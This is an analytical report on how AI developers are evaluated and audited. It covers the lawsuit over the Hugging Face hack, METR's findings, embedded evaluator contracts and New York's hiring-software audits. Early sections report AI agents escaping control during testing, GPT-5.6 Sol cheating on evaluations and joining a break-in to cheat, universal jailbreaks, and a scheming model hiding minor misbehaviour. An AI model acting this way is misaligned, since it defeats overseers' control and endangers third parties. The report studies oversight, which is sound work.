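California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up its profits from the practices at issue. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the Hugging Face hack one of "80 known incidents". International Business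 Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

### What evaluators had found beforehand

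California's complaint against OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The public safety scores gave little warning of it. The AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI second overall and first for risk assessment, partly because the company ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. The attack began during one of OpenAI's own tests, so the testing that earned the company credit was also a source of danger.

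The reviewers' comments were more useful than the overall grades. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. They also gave both OpenAI and Anthropic a D+ for existential safety, which includes whether companies can monitor and control models during internal use. The reviewers could not have known about Anthropic's break-ins, at least one of which dates from April, because Anthropic discovered them only after July.

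Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to predicting later harm. METR found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Weeks later, the model took part in an attack on another company in order to cheat. METR had identified the right tendency, but its finding did not show how likely the model was to break into another company. The match could also be partly luck, because GPT-5.6 Sol was among the most capable models, and its capability alone made a break-in more likely.

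The UK's AI Security Institute reported a different weakness before release. Within hours, it had found universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI says it fixed them. The finding helps in judging what criminals could do with the model, but it could not have predicted the July attack, in which OpenAI had removed the safeguards itself.

### Why this is not a clean test

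A company's public record of incidents depends on how many it has, how many it finds and how many it admits. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in the AI Safety Index, and their break-ins are the best documented of the 2026 incidents. This could mean that the index ranks companies backwards, or that these two companies find and admit more of their incidents.

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year, finds eight and publishes them all, while another has 30 and finds only three. The second developer is more dangerous but will appear safer. Anthropic would have had a clean record if it had not gone back through its logs. Companies may also withhold incidents they know about. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about* (2026) reports that outside researchers found further incidents at OpenAI and say the company had kept them quiet.

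Developers also differ widely in their other disclosures. The Center for AI Safety reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of failing to publish the transparency reports that California law requires for Grok 4.5. Only four of 30 leading AI agents have their own published safety documents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Incident counts would be hard to compare even if every company reported every incident, because a developer that runs a million agent tasks has more chances to fail than one that runs a thousand.

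The number of incidents also depends on how capable a company's models are. A model that cannot find a new software flaw cannot use one to escape, however badly its developer trained or supervised it. The companies at the top of the index build some of the most capable models, so they could have better safety practices than their competitors and still have more incidents. A fairer comparison would use models of similar ability doing similar work.

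Future scores could appear to predict these incidents because they include them. The latest AI Safety Index has a new indicator for major safety incidents and how companies responded. If the Hugging Face attack lowers OpenAI's grade, the new grade will reflect an incident that had already happened. A fair test of prediction would use only grades published before an incident. It would separately count incidents that occurred before a grade was published but came to light afterwards.

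### How long a proper test would take

Now suppose that every company finds and reports every serious incident. A test would compare developers that received a good grade with developers that received a bad one, recording whether each had an incident in each year. One developer observed for one year is a developer-year. To tell yearly incident rates of p₁ and p₂ apart, the test needs about

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

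developer-years in each grade, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the grades make no difference. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call its power.

If the rates are 5% and 10%, the numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 435. With five developers in each grade, the test would take about 87 years. If the rates are 30% and 60%, n falls to about 42, and the test would take about eight years with the same ten developers.

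Even eight years is optimistic, because the formula treats each developer-year as independent. Some companies may be careless year after year in ways their grades don't reflect. If a company's records in any two years have a correlation of 0.2, five companies can never provide more information than 25 independent developer-years (5 ÷ 0.2), however long the test lasts, and the test needs 42. Incidents can also be correlated across companies, since one testing firm's mistakes can lead to incidents at several developers in the same year.

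The companies would not stay the same for eight years either. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F in seven months. Raters also keep revising their methods, so a researcher would have to decide whether an A from 2026 was equivalent to an A from 2034.

### What smaller incidents can stand in for

Detecting a difference in incident rates depends more on the number of incidents than on the number of years. In the example with rates of 5% and 10%, the 870 developer-years would contain only about 65 incidents. A more common type of incident could occur that many times within months. If two models do the same amount of work, about 70 independent incidents between them give an 80% chance of detecting that one model's rate is twice the other's.

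OpenAI alone has reported more than 80 losses of control, which suggests that such events are common enough to study. Researchers would also need to know how many tasks the agents had attempted and which incidents shared a cause. California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but researchers should count it as one incident when testing whether safety scores predict harm.

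With good records, researchers could use smaller incidents to test whether a score predicts the same kind of behaviour outside the laboratory. They could rank models by how often METR catches them cheating, then count unauthorised actions per million tasks in developers' own logs. They could also use blocked escape attempts to test ratings of a developer's security, and the time it takes to notice an escape to test ratings of its monitoring. Such a study could be done in months, but someone other than the developer would need to check the logs.

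Small incidents are a much weaker guide to catastrophes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflected accidents such as falls, which have different causes from explosions. An AI developer could likewise reduce how many files its agents delete by mistake without making it any harder for someone to use its models to build a biological weapon.

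Near misses are more informative when engineers understand how they could lead to a disaster. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how likely significant faults at nuclear plants were to end in damage to the reactor core. It can do this because engineers have worked out which pumps, valves and power supplies would also have to fail. Ajeya Cotra of METR made a comparable judgement about AI when she wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as NPR reports. But AI researchers have not agreed on what the remaining steps are, so another expert could give a very different figure for the same attack.

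A scheming model has reason to avoid minor misbehaviour, so counting small incidents could make it look safer than a less dangerous model that makes more small mistakes.

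## How AI evaluators were paid, admitted and allowed to publish in 2026

Outsiders can check a developer's logs only if the developer gives them access, which developers rarely did until recently. As late as August 2026, evaluators worked in what CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) calls "a relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry.

The Hugging Face breach brought independent AI evaluators to public attention. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let them work inside his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access" there. By the end of November the two companies had announced work with six evaluators, and METR was working with both.

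### Where the money comes from

In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie called the funding of independent assessors brittle, because many were small enough to depend on a single developer's contracts. METR has avoided this by relying on donations. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. METR refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, but it accepts free access and computing credits, which it says have come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

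METR raised $71 million in six months, more than nine times the $7.5 million that AVERI had raised. That would fund about 140 researchers for a year if each cost $500,000 in pay and overheads. But METR competes with AI developers for researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization is struggling to hire enough of them despite the money.

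METR's independence is still disputed despite its funding from donations. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. One such tie is through Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences and invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR also employs people who used to work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Koivula and Tlaie warn that such recruits may still hold shares in their old employer, because AI companies often restrict when staff can sell, and that an assessor may hope to work for the company later. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

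Other nonprofits depend on fewer donors. Epoch AI measures AI progress and does little safety auditing, but it is a useful comparison. Its *Funders* lists large gifts, including about $26 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in 2026. A donor that large can keep an evaluator honest or force it to close, depending on what the donor wants.

Apollo Research and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, are much smaller than the companies they assess. Apollo agreed to place six people at OpenAI for four months, which equals two years of work by one person. At $500,000 per person per year, that would cost $1 million, about the price Brundage and colleagues give for an audit at the second of their four assurance levels.

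Some evaluators are businesses. Vals AI sells evaluations and publishes rankings of models on legal, financial and other professional work. Goodfire sells tools for studying what happens inside a model. An evaluator has a motive to please a client that might buy it, and rules about fees would not remove that motive. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

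The largest evaluator by far is Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, does the evaluating. Accenture reports about 799,000 staff, 9,000 clients and annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, nearly 1,000 times METR's $71 million.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The figure is a forecast of total spending, not a fee.

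Anthropic pays Accenture directly. When it announced the arrangement, it said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that no settled system for this exists yet. This is a fair admission, and an unusual one for a company to make about its own auditor, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by direct payment.

The fee may not be the main conflict. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that it and Accenture were forming a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, Accenture could lose work from clients who had hired it to install Claude. In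 terms of the honesty threshold described earlier, Accenture is like the auditor that also sells consulting, except that its extra income comes from the developer's customers.

Accenture's size, on the other hand, favours accuracy. Spending $200 million a year would take less than 0.3% of its revenue, so it can risk offending Anthropic, and a scandal could damage a much larger business. But the risk of scandal protects accuracy only if Accenture's other clients would leave over a bad AI evaluation, and companies that hire it to run their computer systems might not care much about its opinion of Claude. Accenture was the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen's organisation until 2000, and it kept its clients when Andersen collapsed over Enron.

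The agreement is not exclusive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Accenture will also evaluate for other developers and that Anthropic will add other evaluators.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published minimum terms for embedded evaluators. The signatories, who later numbered over 200, include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They say that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on its findings. They also want evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

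These terms would allow a developer to pay a flat fee. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition about other business because it resells its knowledge of Claude on a large scale. METR takes no fees and would pass more easily, although the terms don't address an evaluator's need to be invited back.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic published a three-tier system for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the lowest tier as narrow investigations that evaluators can publish only with Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risk, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

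OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms below come from Reuters, Mowshowitz, ITPro and UA.News.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Scope | Right to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Planned to match an employee's, with details unsettled at the announcement | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic says it can approve reports by new evaluators | Unsettled at the announcement |
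| Anthropic and SecureBio (lowest tier) | Not stated | Limited | One chapter of a risk report | Only with approval | Anthropic can ask for changes before approving |
| Anthropic's middle tier | Varies | More information | Not stated | Without approval | Yes, but the evaluator can dispute them in public |
| Anthropic and METR (top tier) | METR's donors | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Risks, incidents and company practices | Without approval | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute in public |
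| OpenAI and Apollo | Not stated | Selected models, training data and records, and approved employees | Four agreed claims about subversion | Two reports | Confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | METR's donors | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run | After redaction | Confidential material |
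| OpenAI and Transluce | Not stated | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Gaps in those tests | After redaction | Confidential material |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | The internal workings of models in training | Finding faults, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings | Confidential material |

In every row the developer chose the evaluator, so none of these contracts protects an honest critic as random assignment would.

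METR's contract with Anthropic is the most extensive. Infobae reports that METR's six staff received company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR staff cannot see customer data, privileged legal advice or details of model architecture. METR's right to dispute redactions discourages Anthropic from hiding embarrassing material. If Anthropic removed a paragraph without good reason, METR could tell readers that it had, without revealing the contents.

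Anthropic had earlier given METR the complete version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and METR (2026) judged the redactions in the public version against four criteria.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* also reports that the team works in isolation, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects secrets and should make it harder for goodwill on one project to influence another. But it also means fewer colleagues can check the team's conclusions.

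Anthropic said an outside evaluator should have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. By that standard, Accenture falls short on financial independence as long as Anthropic pays it, and SecureBio falls short on freedom to publish. Anthropic presents the lower tiers as a way to build a working relationship, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review.

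Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom governments place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, Anthropic can end its agreement with METR. The two arrangements also differ in staffing. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He would judge the scheme by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

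### The argument over OpenAI's terms

In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. OpenAI's new contracts give evaluators more than they used to get, including a commitment to evaluations of unreleased models and of how OpenAI trains them.

Critics compared OpenAI's programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss problems with one another. Her comments appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the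 fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but writes that the programme does not keep Altman's promise.

OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

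Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a test to save time, and no document mentions it. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it could not report the skipped test. As in the unravelling argument, reporting the refusal works only if readers treat it as a bad sign. OpenAI has an ordinary reason for the rule, since an employee can be mistaken or pass on gossip.

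OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

### Three dismissals

The rules about employees drew particular attention because six weeks earlier, on 1 October, OpenAI had confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who, in its words, "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator.

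The three safety researchers OpenAI fired were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing its intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a letter the three published says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

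Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She says she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says it did not dismiss any of the three for raising safety concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company as saying that its investigation had found a more serious breach than their letter described. OpenAI declined to give details, citing its practice of keeping employment matters private.

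The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both sides indicate that contact with an evaluator played some part in at least one dismissal, but they disagree about whether anyone broke a rule. The former employees also don't all give the same explanation. Korbak wrote in a post that he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

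Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The dismissals could affect other employees for longer. Those who cannot tell what the three did wrong have a reason to avoid evaluators altogether, and an auditor who works only from documents may never learn what the staff left out of them.

### Who controls the findings

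Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately asking for strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of the two said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. The terms Anthropic gave METR a week later are consistent with that.

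Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. But Reuters saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The companies have reason to worry about confidentiality, since an evaluator who learns a training method at one developer could carry it to another.

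The negotiators discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets with only modest drawbacks if it covered individuals, but it would limit each evaluator to one client if it covered whole organisations. Under the threshold described earlier, going from five clients to one raises the chance of exposure needed to keep an evaluator honest from 10% to 50%. METR's agreements with both developers suggest that neither has insisted on applying the rule to whole organisations.

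The METR and Redwood investigation is the clearest example of these pressures. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted parts of their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got.

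They also said that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This statement is direct evidence that an evaluator's need for future access can affect what it writes, even when the developer pays it nothing. It does not show that any conclusion was wrong, and the report still revealed how large the attack was.

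### The White House Accord

Outside evaluation now has some political support. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". One of its four safety measures is a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports.

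The accord does not specify how an evaluation should work, so a developer could plausibly keep its promise by choosing a lenient firm, paying it and limiting what it sees. OpenAI has already cited the accord in connection with its November contracts. Mowshowitz thinks those contracts may well satisfy the accord but fall short of what Altman promised.

The accord could help evaluation last without making it much more accurate. Credit rating agencies gained customers from rules that required a rating but left its quality to the agencies. Those rules were law, though, whereas a developer that abandoned the accord would face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

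### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI rating involves Chatbot Arena, a public website that rates models on popularity rather than safety. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking, which developers often quote when they release a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that a few developers could test several private versions of a model on the site and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

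This is rating shopping with a single rater. If all 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, even though the website counts every vote honestly.

Singh and colleagues also found uneven access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of all contest data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Training on such data improved a model's results on a related test. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they also had an interest in the result.

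LMArena replied that its rules on private testing were public, that every developer could submit models, and that some of the paper's figures were wrong. It objected that the training result came from a test judged by an AI model, not by real voters. It also argued that a model's published score eventually depends on new votes cast after release, so an initial score inflated by luck would not last.

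The last point deals well with luck, but less well with selection. Developers who try 27 versions can also find one that voters really do prefer, perhaps because it is chattier or more flattering. New votes would confirm that preference without showing that the model is better at anything else. For example, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned for conversation reached second place, and Meta publicised the result, but the version it released to the public came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer about the difference, and LMArena then tightened its own rules.

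After the study, LMArena promised to change how it chose which models to show visitors, but it did not end private testing. A Google image model appeared on the site under the name "nano-banana" in August 2025, before Google announced it. Meanwhile, LMArena had turned from a university project into a company. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and others, so the companies it ranks are now among its customers. Despite the criticism, it raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

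Developers could use the same tactic on a safety rating if they were able to test many versions of a model or its safeguards and publish only one result. Readers would need to know how many versions the developer had submitted and whether the published result came from the version being sold.

### Whether payment has softened any findings

Nobody has publicly shown that a paid AI safety evaluator softened a finding to please a developer. Accenture's work for Anthropic is too new to provide much evidence either way. The known cases of pressure involve access and editing, and the clearest one involves nonprofits.

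Those nonprofits have also published unwelcome results. METR wrote that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. METR also disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's unusual rate of cheating, even though OpenAI had to approve its report. Developers evidently tolerate some criticism, at least from an evaluator whose approval they value. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, nevertheless told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

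Only a few developers build the most advanced models, and few organisations have the skill and permission to examine them, so losing one relationship could matter a great deal. AFP reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. The shortage of evaluators gives METR some bargaining power that a new evaluator lacks, because a developer that dismissed METR would find few replacements with the same reputation.

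Softening would also be hard to detect, because readers of the finished report would not see that an evaluator had chosen a gentler word, left out a suspicion or stopped looking a week early.

Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR, so a rough version of Gujarat's backchecks may be possible there. If both evaluators examined the same model with the same access and recorded their findings before seeing each other's, outsiders could see whether the paid evaluator was consistently milder. One comparison would prove little, because the two also differ in skill and in their other business with Anthropic. Several comparisons, with other evaluators and developers, would start to separate the effect of payment from the habits of one evaluator.

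## What happens when algorithm audits are required by law

Anthropic and OpenAI invite their outside evaluators, but the law has required audits of some other companies since 2023. New York City began requiring employers to commission audits of some of their hiring software that July, and the European Union put a similar duty on the largest online platforms a month later. These laws deal with more ordinary harms than AI catastrophes, but in both places the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as in most of the newer schemes for AI developers.

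### New York City's law on hiring software

Many employers use software to score job applicants or decide which ones a recruiter will see. New York City's Local Law 144 applies when an employer relies on such a tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. According to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the employer must ensure that the tool has had an independent bias audit before using it, and the audit must be repeated every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

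The audit compares how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass the screening, the women's impact ratio is 0.8, which is their pass rate divided by the men's. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer with a very biased tool can comply by reporting the bias.

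Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) tested the law by having 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had a total of 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

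Some of the 95% of employers may have been exempt, either because they did not use hiring software or because they gave it too little weight for the law to apply. Two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives its scores. Outsiders can't see that weight, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

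In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Posting a low impact ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fine. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 1% chance of getting caught would face an expected fine of about $5,500, which is a weak reason to publish damaging evidence.

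An employer in this position can commission an honest audit and suppress the result, so it does not need a lenient auditor. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas auditors in the companion study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that level. Suppression would explain the difference, but Wright and colleagues could not rule out that the published figures were wrong or that the audited tools were unusually fair.

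### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. The audits covered roughly 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

The law did not create steady demand. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the software, and others may have posted a new audit where nobody found it.

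The mandate did make some unfavourable results public. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that a very low share of ratios were low, but the two findings are compatible because each report contains many ratios. Their 13 distinct reports had about 30 each, so if the low ratios were scattered at random, about half of the reports would have contained at least one.

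Missing data make both good and bad results hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has A known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and there are x more applicants whose group nobody recorded. The group's true selection rate then lies somewhere between

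S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x)

Both limits assume that all the unrecorded applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that they all failed, and the upper limit that they all passed. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, 50 unrecorded applicants would mean that the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

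Other audits revealed little about the software even when the arithmetic was right. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another audit the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legal, but applicants can't learn from those results how the tool works at any one of the companies.

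In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1. This mistake should have been easy to catch, because the law defines the ratio by comparison with the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, sometimes without demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

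### Who checked the auditors in New York

For the first two years, academics and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did most of the visible checking. Two of the *Auditing the Audits* researchers work at the ACLU. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025.

The department relied on complaints, but few could reach it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says one caller was told to complain to the employer.

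The department had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, involving their quality, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, so the department's review covered only employers that had published something.

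If all 17 problems were real, the department caught about 6% of them. By the threshold given earlier, an auditor with four clients and a 50% chance of losing one over a bad report stays honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 12.5%. The comparison is rough, because employers rather than auditors were probably responsible for some of the problems. It also understates the system's weakness, because the threshold assumes that an exposed auditor loses every client, while the city fines only the employer.

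The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and get more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who report these refusals, write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

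Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no such power, while the Comptroller found that it had the power but rarely used it.

The department has since toughened its enforcement in general. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency and a settlement of over $5 million with food delivery platforms. Those cases concerned illegal fees and minimum pay, not hiring software. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such software affects employees.

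The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that, since January 2026, Illinois employers violate civil rights law if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect. This gives them a reason to find out whether their software is biased, whereas New York employers can reduce their legal risk by not publishing what they know.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

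Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each of them by name, so a company cannot decide for itself that the law doesn't apply, although it can challenge the designation in court. This avoids the null compliance that Wright and colleagues found in New York.

Each designated platform must pay every year for an independent audit of whether it meets its duties under the act. Those duties include assessing the risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content, and taking steps to reduce them. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Platforms that break the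 act risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

Demand for audits has been much steadier than in New York because the companies that must be audited are named and the fines are large. Large accounting firms do much of the auditing. EY, for example, audited Meta and Google in the first round, and KPMG audited TikTok. Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors of New York's hiring tools, audited Wikipedia.

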